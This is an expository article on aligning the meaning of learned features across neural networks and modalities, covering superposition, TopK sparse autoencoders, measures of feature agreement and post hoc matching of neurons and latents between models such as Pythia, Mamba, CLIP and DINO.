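# Aligning the Meaning of Learned Features Across Neural Networks and Modalities

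## What are learned features, and why do they not line up between networks?

Feature alignment is the task of finding which learned features of one neural network correspond in meaning to which features of another. A feature is a property of the input that a network has learned to represent, such as a dog's face in an image or the fact that a passage is in Korean. Researchers can extract thousands or millions of features from a single network, but each extraction has its own numbering and coordinate system. If two networks both represent dog faces, comparing their feature numbers or coordinates directly will not reveal the match. The task is harder when one network takes images as input and the other takes captions.

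### Activations, directions and superposition

At each layer, a network turns its input into a vector of numbers called the activation. A language model produces one vector per token, which is a word or part of a word. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and produces one vector per patch. The length of the vector is the layer's width, usually several hundred to several thousand numbers. In transformers, researchers often take activations from the residual stream, the running sum of what the layers have computed so far.

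What exactly counts as a feature is less settled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions and thought it unwise to commit to one too early. Their working picture has spread anyway: a feature is a direction in activation space, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of the directions of the features that are present,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

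where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly the feature is present, and $b$ is a constant offset. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

Some features have their own neuron (a single coordinate of the vector), but others share one. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

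The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features cannot all have their own axis. Elhage and colleagues produced this effect by training a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

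Directions that are not at right angles interfere, so when one feature is present, its neighbours appear faintly present too. This does little harm if features rarely occur together. It does even less in large spaces, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use the known result that when vectors far outnumber the $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least about $1/\sqrt{m}$. For $m = 2048$ that is a cosine of only 0.022. They also found strong superposition in four families of open language models, which have to fit more than fifty thousand tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions.

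Superposition is probably not the only reason a neuron responds to several features. Bricken and colleagues give the example of one on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model assigns the correct token a probability of 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for either A or B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two features, even though nothing is in superposition.

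### The TopK sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network used to try to recover features from the activations of a larger, frozen network. It learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set called the dictionary, which normally holds several times more directions than the activation space has dimensions. Each direction is the decoder direction of one latent, a unit of the autoencoder's code. Researchers hope that each latent represents one feature.

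Much of the work on alignment builds on the TopK version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, introduced for language models:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b$ from the activation $x$ and multiplies the result by a matrix with one row per latent, which gives every latent a score. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, producing the code $z$. The decoder multiplies each kept score by its latent's direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), sums the results and adds $b$ to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts both matrices and $b$ to make $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible.

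Take a space of two dimensions and a dictionary of three latents, with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Let the encoder rows equal the decoder directions, let $b$ be zero and let $k = 1$. For the activation $x = (1.2, 1.7)$ the scores are

- latent 1: $1.2$
- latent 2: $1.7$
- latent 3: $0.6 \times 1.2 + 0.8 \times 1.7 = 2.08$

TopK keeps latent 3, so the code is $(0, 0, 2.08)$ and the reconstruction is $2.08 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.248, 1.664)$. The squared error is $0.0036$. The activation points almost exactly along the third direction, so the scores of latents 1 and 2 were almost entirely interference. If the decoder had used all three scores, the reconstruction would have been $(2.448, 3.364)$, about twice as long as the activation, with a squared error of $4.33$.

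Earlier sparse autoencoders, including the one Bricken and colleagues trained, kept codes sparse by penalizing the size of the latent values. Gao and colleagues point out that this penalty shrinks all the values towards zero and that its strength needs tuning, whereas TopK fixes the number of active latents directly.

Some latents stop activating. A latent that never makes the top $k$ contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error provides no signal for improving it. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their latents died. They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder, which has 16 million latents, by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the remaining error.

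The standard score for a reconstruction is variance explained, also written R² or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \lVert x_j - \hat{x}_j \rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert x_j - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

The sums run over all test activations, and $\bar{x}$ is their mean. If the activations vary around their mean by a total of 100 and the reconstruction misses by a total of 20, the score is 0.8. Always predicting the mean scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. For reference, in *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a separate dictionary for each of four language models and got scores from 0.81 to 0.87.

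A high score does not show that the latents are the network's real features. Gao and colleagues mention the limiting case of an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a direction for every possible activation, but it would explain nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, treats reconstruction and the recovery of features as separate achievements. Two known faults matter for alignment because either can make a concept look absent from a network that represents it. In splitting, one concept is spread over several latents. In absorption, a specialised latent encodes part of what a broader one would otherwise represent, so a latent for animals might not activate on dogs because the dog latent already encodes the animal part.

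### The networks under comparison

A handful of networks come up again and again in this research, largely because they learned from such different material.

| Network | Input | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | images and text, through two encoders | matching images with their captions |
| SigLIP | images and text, through two encoders | matching images with their captions |
| DINO (usually version 2) | images | agreement between different crops of one image, and hidden patches; no text or labels |
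| Supervised vision transformer (ViT) | images | predicting the category labels of ImageNet, a large photo collection |
| Language models such as Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 | text | predicting the next token, each with its own tokenizer |

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens. Two language models can produce different numbers of activations for the same sentence if one model's tokenizer cuts a long word into two tokens and the other's cuts it into four.

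Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, chose DINOv2, SigLIP and the supervised transformer for this variety. The networks also differ in how well a dictionary fits them. Dictionaries trained on each network separately explained about 80% of the variance for DINOv2 and about 70% for each of the other two.

### Why latent 17 is not latent 17

If latent 17 in a dictionary for DINO responds to dog faces, latent 17 in a dictionary for CLIP might respond to keypads or be dead. This mismatch has several causes, any one of which would be enough to produce it.

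The numbering of latents is arbitrary. In the toy dictionary above, swapping the encoder rows and decoder directions of latents 1 and 3 changes the code for $(1.2, 1.7)$ from $(0, 0, 2.08)$ to $(2.08, 0, 0)$ but leaves the reconstruction and the loss unchanged. The same holds for any reordering. If $P$ is a permutation matrix, replacing $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $P W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ with $W_{\text{dec}} P^{\top}$ shuffles the code and then unshuffles it, because $P^{\top} P$ is the identity. Training depends only on the loss, so it doesn't favor one order over another. Three latents have 6 possible orders. For the 6,144 latents that Thasarathan and colleagues used, the number of possible orders has more than twenty thousand digits.

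Comparing decoder directions instead of feature numbers also fails, since the axes of activation space are often as arbitrary as the numbering. Elhage and colleagues explain this with word vectors. If all of them are multiplied by an invertible matrix and the inverse is built into the weights that come next, the model behaves identically. Rotating the toy space by 90 degrees in this way turns the third direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$, into $(-0.8, 0.6)$. The feature and the network's behaviour are unchanged, but the cosine similarity between the two directions is zero. Directions can change even within one network. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, followed features through an 18-layer model and found that many pointed in substantially different directions at different layers.

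Cosine similarity often can't be computed between features from different networks, because it is undefined for vectors with different numbers of dimensions. Of the four language models that Ognev and colleagues studied, three have residual streams 2,048 numbers wide and the fourth has one 1,152 wide. The typical size of an activation also varied by three orders of magnitude across those models, so a latent value of 5 could be enormous in one and negligible in another.

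Features can also differ by chance, because what a sparse autoencoder learns depends on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that dictionaries for the same layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features when nothing but the random seed differed. However, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features that fail to recur tend to matter little for reconstruction.

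Going back to neurons would avoid the randomness of the autoencoder, and neurons are a better unit of analysis than their reputation suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 200 neurons accounted for the behaviour almost completely, which is as compact as the explanation using autoencoder latents. Neurons therefore help explain a single network, but they do little for comparing two, because the neurons within a layer can also be reordered without changing what the network computes.

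### What can still be compared

Behaviour on shared inputs can carry over between networks even if numbers and directions do not. Researchers run the same material through both networks and look at which latents become active together. This requires paired data, meaning inputs whose activations in the two networks describe the same thing. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) calls each source of activations a stream and uses two kinds of pair: one image run through both DINO and CLIP, and an image together with its caption.

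Making pairs takes some care. Thasarathan and colleagues had to resample DINOv2's grid of patches so that each patch covered the same part of the picture in every network. For language models, Ognev and colleagues divided each model's tokens into windows that spell out the same text and took the activation at the end of each window. Images and captions make looser pairs because a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. A latent for the texture of a wall may have no counterpart on the text side, however good the method.

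The practical reason to align features is that researchers currently need a new dictionary and a new set of labels for each new model. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens' worth of activations from GPT-4, and it does not work on the activations of any other model. Someone, or more often another language model, then has to look at what activates each latent and write a description. Ognev and colleagues point to Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for its Gemma 2 models, which has a separate dictionary for each model and layer and millions of latents to describe. Whatever researchers learned about a latent in an old model, they have to find again in the new one. To avoid this, they can try to match the two dictionaries after training, which Lindsey and colleagues expected to be difficult because of the randomness in training, or they can train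 one sparse code for all the networks from the start.

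## How is agreement in meaning between two features measured?

Whether researchers match two dictionaries after training or train one code for several networks, they have to check that a latent means the same thing in each network. "Means the same" can refer to at least six kinds of agreement:

- The latents are active on the same inputs.
- Their activations rise and fall together.
- The inputs that activate them most have the same labels.
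- Their decoder directions point the same way.
- The same description in words fits both.
- Changing either latent has the same effect on the network's output.

Two latents can agree in one of these ways and not in another. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves this for directions and activity with two small constructions. Suppose a network represents how angry a message is as the strength of a single direction. A dictionary could use one latent for strengths up to 2 and another for strengths above 2. The two latents would have identical directions but would never be active together. Now suppose that two perpendicular directions always appear together at equal strength. If a dictionary had one latent for each, their activations would match on every input, but the cosine between their directions would be 0. Reconstruction is perfect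 in both cases, so the reconstruction error does not reveal the disagreement.

Latents with similar directions can also differ in their effects on the output. Suvorikova and colleagues describe two directions that share a large component and have opposite small ones. If the small component is a tenth the size of the large one, the cosine between the directions is 0.98. But if the later layers respond only to the small component, the two latents have exactly opposite effects on the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) similarly argues that one cannot tell what changing a single latent will do from the inputs that activate it.

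Researchers usually test descriptions and effects in addition to the other kinds of agreement, which are easier to compute for thousands of latents at once. The common measures differ in what they need:

| Measure | What it compares | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | strength of activation, input by input | paired data |
| Co-fire proportion | which inputs activate the latent | paired data, a threshold |
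| Firing entropy | how often the latent is active in each network | comparable test data, a threshold |
| Jaccard overlap | labels of the most activating inputs | labelled data |
| Decoder cosine | directions | one activation space, no data |
| Cross-reconstruction R² | whole codes | paired data, decoders that share a code |
| Multimodal monosemanticity score | content of the activating inputs | a third encoder, no pairs |

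### Correlation of activations

Let $u_i$ be a latent's activation on input $i$ in one network, and $v_i$ the activation of its supposed counterpart on the paired input in the other. Their Pearson correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (u_i - \bar u)(v_i - \bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - \bar u)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (v_i - \bar v)^2}}$$

where $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the means. It ranges from −1 to 1. Multiplying all of one latent's activations by a thousand leaves it unchanged, which is useful when the typical size of an activation differs so much between models.

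Most latents are zero on nearly every input, so including the zeros can change the correlation a lot. Ognev and colleagues include them. Suppose a latent's activations on five inputs are 0, 0, 0, 2 and 4 in one network and 0, 0, 0, 4 and 2 in the other. The correlation is 0.69 over all five inputs, but −1 over the two where the latent is active. When the zeros are included, a fairly high correlation can therefore come mostly from the latent being active on the same inputs in both networks, even if the strengths of its activations don't match. But if the zeros are left out, two latents that are never active together get no score.

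When two dictionaries are trained separately, a latent in one has no designated counterpart in the other. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a different architecture. For each Pythia latent, they computed the correlation with every Mamba latent over a million tokens and kept the highest. This measure isn't symmetric, because the Mamba latent that best matches a Pythia latent may correlate more strongly with another Pythia latent. It also favors larger dictionaries, because adding candidates can only raise the highest correlation.

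A higher correlation does not always mean a closer match in meaning. When Wang and colleagues inspected matched pairs by hand, those with correlations near 1 mostly responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. Pairs that responded to more complex themes mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, so a strict cutoff favours simple features. Both latents in these lower-scoring pairs responded to the theme, but which one responded more strongly varied by passage.

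Splitting a latent into several also lowers the score. Suvorikova and colleagues use a correlation that does not subtract the means. Suppose a latent in one dictionary is split into four in another. Each of the four matches the original's activation on a different set of inputs, is zero elsewhere, and accounts for a quarter of the original's squared activation. The original's similarity to each is then $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$, although together the four reproduce it exactly.

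To handle such cases, they treat each latent's share of its dictionary's total squared activation as mass and look for a way to move one dictionary's mass onto the other's, favoring moves between latents with similar activations. They tried this on dictionaries for a tiny model trained on children's stories, where two latents from different dictionaries both responded to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 99% of one latent's mass went to the other, but this made up only 55% of the other's mass. So correspondence can be partial, and its degree can depend on which latent is used as the reference.

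The measurement also depends on the test data. For the same dictionaries, the average cost of moving the mass was 2.6% higher on family stories than on animal stories.

### Active on the same inputs

Thasarathan and colleagues ignore strength and record only whether a latent "fires", meaning that its activation exceeds a threshold. Let $F^{(i)}$ be the set of inputs on which the latent fires in network $i$, and let $C$ be the set on which it fires in all $M$ networks at once. The co-fire proportion for network $i$ is

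$$\text{CFP}^{(i)} = \frac{|C|}{|F^{(i)}|}$$

They also compute the firing entropy, which shows how evenly the firing is spread over the networks:

$$\text{FE} = -\frac{1}{\log M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} p^{(i)} \log p^{(i)}, \qquad p^{(i)} = \frac{|F^{(i)}|}{\sum_j |F^{(j)}|}$$

The entropy is 1 if the latent fires equally often in every network and 0 if it fires in only one.

Equal counts do not show that the latent responds to the same things. Suppose it fires on 100 images in each of two networks, but no image appears in both sets. Each network has half of the firing, so the entropy is

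$$-\frac{1}{\log 2}\left(\tfrac12 \log \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \log \tfrac12\right) = 1$$

The co-fire proportion is $0/100 = 0$. The entropy would be perfect even if the latent responded to dogs in one network and keypads in the other.

The co-fire proportion is calculated separately for each network, and the values can differ widely. If a latent fires on 100 images in network A, and on those same images plus 900 others in network B, its co-fire proportion is 1 for A and 0.1 for B. One would expect these values if the latent represented poodles in A and dogs in general in B. The entropy is 0.44, which shows only that the latent fires more often in one network than in the other.

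With three networks, a latent counts as co-firing only when it fires in all of them. If two networks share a latent perfectly and the third never uses it, its co-fire proportion is 0 in the first two, but its entropy is $\log 2 / \log 3 \approx 0.63$, so it helps to look at both numbers.

Very common latents can co-fire by chance. If a latent fires on a random 90% of image patches in each of two networks, its co-fire proportion will be about 0.9. Some methods also force all the networks to use the same active latents, so part of the agreement comes from the method.

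Ognev and colleagues reduce chance overlap by comparing only the 50 text positions where a latent is most active in each model. Among 300,000 positions, two unrelated sets of 50 would share $50 \times 50 / 300{,}000 \approx 0.008$ positions on average, so even a few shared positions are strong evidence of a connection. But a latent may be active at thousands of other positions, where the models could disagree without affecting the count.

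### Overlap of labels

Two latents that are often active on the same photographs, such as one for skis and one for snow, may still stand for different things. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues objected to earlier work because co-activation and good reconstruction might reflect concepts that are correlated but distinct, so they compared the images' human labels.

For each latent and each stream, they take the 50 test images with the highest activations and count how often each label occurs. These counts form the latent's label profile. If label $k$ occurs $A_k$ times in stream A's profile and $B_k$ times in stream B's, the generalized Jaccard similarity is

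$$J = \frac{\sum_k \min(A_k, B_k)}{\sum_k \max(A_k, B_k)}$$

It is 1 for identical profiles and 0 for profiles with no label in common. For example:

| Label | Stream A | Stream B | Smaller count | Larger count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bus | 30 | 25 | 25 | 30 |
| car | 15 | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| road | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| tree | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 40 | 60 |

The similarity is $40/60 \approx 0.67$. The two sets of images need not overlap, so a latent can score well by responding to different photographs of buses in each stream.

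The score depends heavily on the labels and can change even when the latents stay the same. If the dataset had one label for vehicles instead of separate ones for buses and cars, both profiles would contain 45 vehicles, and the similarity would rise to $45/55 \approx 0.82$. If the annotators had overlooked the bus in 10 of stream B's images, the similarity would fall to $30/60 = 0.5$. Coarse labels can also hide differences between latents. For example, a latent for wheels and a latent for windscreens might both have profiles full of buses and cars.

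Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used Open Images, a large photo collection in which one image can have several labels. They acknowledge that the labels are incomplete and may not match the features a sparse autoencoder finds. Multiple labels also bring back the problem of skis and snow, because a photograph of a skier may well have both labels, which would then appear in both latents' profiles. The score is more useful for comparing two methods on the same labels than as an absolute measure of shared meaning.

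### Cosine of decoder directions

If two dictionaries rebuild the same activations, their latents can be compared without any data. The cosine between decoder directions $d$ and $d'$ is

$$\cos(d, d') = \frac{\sum_i d_i\, d'_i}{\lVert d \rVert\, \lVert d' \rVert}$$

*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) uses this to match features between layers of one model, and notes that correlating activations would take a lot of data. Thasarathan and colleagues use it to compare a dictionary trained on DINOv2 alone with the part of their shared dictionary that reconstructs DINOv2's activations.

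The cutoff for a match is a convention. Thasarathan and colleagues require a cosine above 0.5, whereas Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, require at least 0.7. The two papers' percentages of matched latents are therefore not directly comparable.

The cosine formula doesn't work between networks, because it multiplies the two directions coordinate by coordinate and each network has its own coordinate system. This is true even when the networks have equal widths, as with Pythia and Mamba, which both have activations of 768 numbers. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$, positive or negative, and a perfectly matching pair of features should score no better if the coordinate systems are unrelated. Researchers could first fit a map from one space to the other, but that requires paired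 data, and the cosine's main advantage was that it needed no data.

### Rebuilding one network from another's code

Cross-reconstruction tests a whole code at once. Researchers compute the code $z_j^s$ from stream $s$ on input $j$ and pass it through the decoder $D_t$ of stream $t$. They then compare the result with stream $t$'s real activation $x_j^t$:

$$R^2_{s \to t} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j \lVert x_j^t - D_t(z_j^s) \rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert x_j^t - \bar{x}^t \rVert^2}$$

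This is the formula for variance explained, except that the code comes from another stream. Here $\bar{x}^t$ is the mean of stream $t$'s activations. The test makes sense only if the decoders share a code. If the dictionaries were trained separately, latent 17 of one code would activate an unrelated direction in the other network.

A difference in scale alone can produce a bad score. Suppose the mean activation is zero and the reconstruction always points in the right direction but is three times as long as the activation. The error is then twice as long as the activation, its square is four times as large, and the score is $1 - 4 = -3$, even though the correlation between the activations could be perfect. Ognev and colleagues rescale each code to the size of the target model's code before decoding it. Their main cross-reconstruction scores therefore depend on that size, one number per input,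 which a user running only the source model would not have.

A good score can also mislead, because large components of the activation dominate it. Delisle and Tan studied models in which a few huge activations put most of the variance along a single direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, that direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance. Their ordinary sparse autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in all other directions, which together account for only about 0.1% of the total.

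They measured reconstruction within one model, but cross-reconstruction uses the same formula. If the target were a model like this, a code that got only the dominant direction right would score about 0.999, even if the networks had no other concept in common. Ognev and colleagues use activations from a layer without such outliers. They still caution that averaging over all tokens gives little weight to rare ones, so a latent for a rare concept could mean different things in two models while barely affecting the score.

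The score also does not show which latents carried the information. If kitchens usually contain ovens, a decoder can learn to add part of the oven direction whenever the kitchen latent is active. This improves the reconstruction even though the kitchen latent does not represent ovens.

### Similarity according to a third encoder

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a measure for latents that should respond to two modalities, such as images and text. It needs neither labels nor paired data. For one latent, the calculation goes as follows:

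1. Collect all the test images and all the test captions that activate the latent. Call the activations $a_i$ for image $i$ and $c_j$ for caption $j$.
2. Run these images and captions through a separate encoder that handles both modalities, and compute the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ for every combination of an image and a caption.
3. Give each combination the weight $a_i c_j$, and divide by the sum of the weights so that they add up to 1.
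4. Take the weighted average of the similarities.

The result is the multimodal monosemanticity score:

$$\text{MMS} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i\, c_j\, S_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} a_i\, c_j}$$

Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 on a photo of a bus and 1 on a photo of a tram. Among the captions, it has an activation of 3 on "a red bus" and 1 on "a bowl of soup". If the separate encoder gives the bus caption a similarity of 0.8 to the bus photo and 0.6 to the tram photo, and the soup caption a similarity of 0.1 to both, the score is

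$$\frac{6 \times 0.8 + 2 \times 0.1 + 3 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.1}{12} = 0.575$$

Without the soup caption, the score would be about 0.73. If the latent responds to only one modality, there are no combinations to average, so the score is set to 0. The score applies to a single latent, unlike the Bridge Score, which links pairs of different latents.

Kaushik and colleagues also report scores within one modality, comparing images with images or captions with captions. Their printed formula contains a factor that would make all of these scores zero, so the factor was probably meant to exclude only the comparison of an input with itself.

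The result can be no more reliable than the separate encoder. If that encoder places buses and trams close together, a latent that responds to buses in images and trams in captions will score well. Kaushik and colleagues evaluated dictionaries for one version of CLIP using another version, which may well have some of the same faults. The typical similarity between an image and a matching caption also varies from encoder to encoder, so a score of 0.3 means little by itself. Kaushik and colleagues compare their scores with those of the original CLIP coordinates.

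Because the weights always add up to 1, the score also does not reflect how often the latent is active in each modality. A latent that responds to a thousand photographs of buses but only one caption about a bus almost never activates on text, yet it can score as high as one that responds to a thousand of each.

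## How well do features match when each network is analysed separately?

The oldest way to find corresponding features is post hoc matching. Researchers analyse each network separately, run both on the same inputs and look for pairs of units (neurons or sparse autoencoder latents) that behave alike. The method needs no joint training, so it works on sparse autoencoders that have already been trained.

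### From correlations to pairs

The starting point is a matrix of correlations, with one row for each unit of network A and one column for each unit of network B. For three units each, it might look like this:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

For each unit of A, the simplest rule picks the unit of B with the highest correlation in that row. A1 and A2 are both matched to B1, and A3 is matched to B3. B2 is left unmatched, even though its correlation with A1 is 0.8. Starting from network B gives different pairs, because B1 and B2 are both matched to A1, which leaves A2 unmatched.

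A one-to-one assignment uses every unit exactly once and maximizes the sum of the correlations. With three units in each network, there are six possible assignments. The best is A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3, with a sum of 2.0. Keeping the strongest pair, A1–B1, would limit the sum to 1.5, because A2 would then have to be matched with B2 or B3. Trying every assignment is infeasible for thousands of units, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of units.

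A stricter rule keeps a pair only if each unit is the other's best match. In the example, it keeps A1–B1 and A3–B3 and leaves A2 and B2 unmatched.

All three rules accept A3–B3, whose correlation is only 0.4. Matching returns pairs even when the networks have nothing in common, so the pairs mean little without a threshold or a control.

### Matching neurons

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had five convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image. They correlated the filters' activations between networks over ImageNet's validation images, one layer at a time. In the first layer, 83% of the filters had a partner in another network with a correlation above 0.5. The share fell to 63% in the second layer, 37% in the third and 8% in the fourth, then rose to 25%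 in the fifth.

The choice of correlation does not seem to explain the poor matches. When Li and colleagues used mutual information instead, which also detects nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

The one-to-one assignment gave most of the well-matched filters their best partner. Where it didn't, the assigned partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might cover the range of human faces with six filters and the other with five. A one-to-one assignment would then pair the sixth filter with an almost unrelated one, even though both networks represent faces.

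They therefore tried to predict each filter's activation from a weighted sum of the other network's filters, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. An average of 4.7 filters was enough in the first layer and 2.5 in the second, with a moderate loss of accuracy. In the later layers, predictions were poor even without the penalty. Small groups of filters seem to cover the same subspace in both networks, at least in the early layers, though the individual filters differ.

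*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended matching to networks with different architectures and tasks. Its eight image models included a supervised classifier, CLIP, DINO and three image generators. The researchers fed 1,600 images from a generator to the other models and correlated the units' activations at every position in the images. They kept a pair of units if each was among the other's five best matches. Because one network often has several units for edges or faces, they also matched the generator with itself and grouped the duplicates. This typically yielded only about 50 concepts, including heads, hands, contours and skin tone, from networks with thousands of units.

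Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied how the number of such neurons changes as models grow, using language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. They kept only mutual best partners. The number of matched neurons $R$ followed a power law in the total number of neurons $x$,

$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

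The language models ranged from about 40 thousand to 2 million neurons, a fifty-fold difference. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the largest model would have about ten times as many matched neurons as the smallest, but their share of all neurons would be about a fifth as large.

This growth in matches must depend on something the networks learn, not just on larger models having more candidates, because untrained networks yielded few matches and no trend with size. Dravid and colleagues also found that the matched neurons were more selective in larger models. They explain both results by superposition: a neuron devoted to one important feature looks similar in every network, while neurons that mix many features do so differently in each.

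### Matching latents across language models

If mixing is what makes neurons hard to match, autoencoder latents should match better. In the comparison of Pythia with Mamba, they did. Wang and colleagues found almost no similarity between the two models' neurons, but the average Pythia latent had a highest correlation of 0.74 with a Mamba latent. To put this number in context, they ran two easier comparisons:

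| Compared with the original Pythia dictionaries | Mean highest correlation |
|---|---|
| New dictionaries for the same model | 0.81 |
| Dictionaries for a Pythia model trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Dictionaries for Mamba | 0.74 |

A perfect match would score 1, so the Mamba comparison falls short by 0.26. Retraining the autoencoders on the same model accounts for 0.19 of that gap, switching to a different model adds 0.05, and switching to a different architecture adds 0.02. The last figure may be a little too low, because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia and therefore twice as many dictionaries in which to find a good match. Even so, most of the mismatch seems to come from the autoencoders.

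Matched latents were also at similar relative depths. The match for a latent from layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers was usually near layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired latents from different Pythia, Gemma and Llama models in the same way. They correlated activations token by token, so the two models had to share a tokenizer. They then removed pairs that responded mainly to padding, spaces or punctuation, pairs with no keyword in common among their five most activating tokens, and pairs whose latent shared its partner with other latents. Typically, about 20% of the pairs remained.

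For these pairs, Lan and colleagues tested whether the decoder directions are arranged similarly in both models, which compares whole spaces more than single features. Between middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the similarity was 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.009 for shuffled pairs. This is strong evidence for the surviving pairs, but the filter had already selected them for overlapping meaning. Some of the other 80% may also have counterparts, since Lan and colleagues removed many latents for punctuation marks and other single tokens, and Wang and colleagues found their highest correlations among latents of this kind.

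Post hoc matching also gives weaker agreement than joint training. Ognev and colleagues trained separate dictionaries for four language models and paired each latent with its best match, which gives a total at least as high as any one-to-one assignment. The latents of their jointly trained dictionary still had correlations 1.8 times as high.

### Two dictionaries for one network

When dictionaries are trained separately, no matching method can be expected to find more agreement between two networks than between two dictionaries for the same network. Paulo and Belrose measured this ceiling by training two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same data in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed.

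They ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the cosines between decoder directions and once on those between encoder rows. They counted a latent as shared if both runs matched it to the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. By this criterion, 42% of the latents were shared. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B uses the same criterion on a dictionary with 131,000 latents.

Most latents kept the same partner under the best-partner rule, so the choice of matching rule made little difference. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries.

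A latent without a counterpart can still be meaningful. One in Paulo and Belrose's experiment responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. The algorithm paired it with a latent in the other dictionary that responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages, and the cosine between the two was only 0.10. A researcher who trained only the second dictionary would have missed the latent for court citations.

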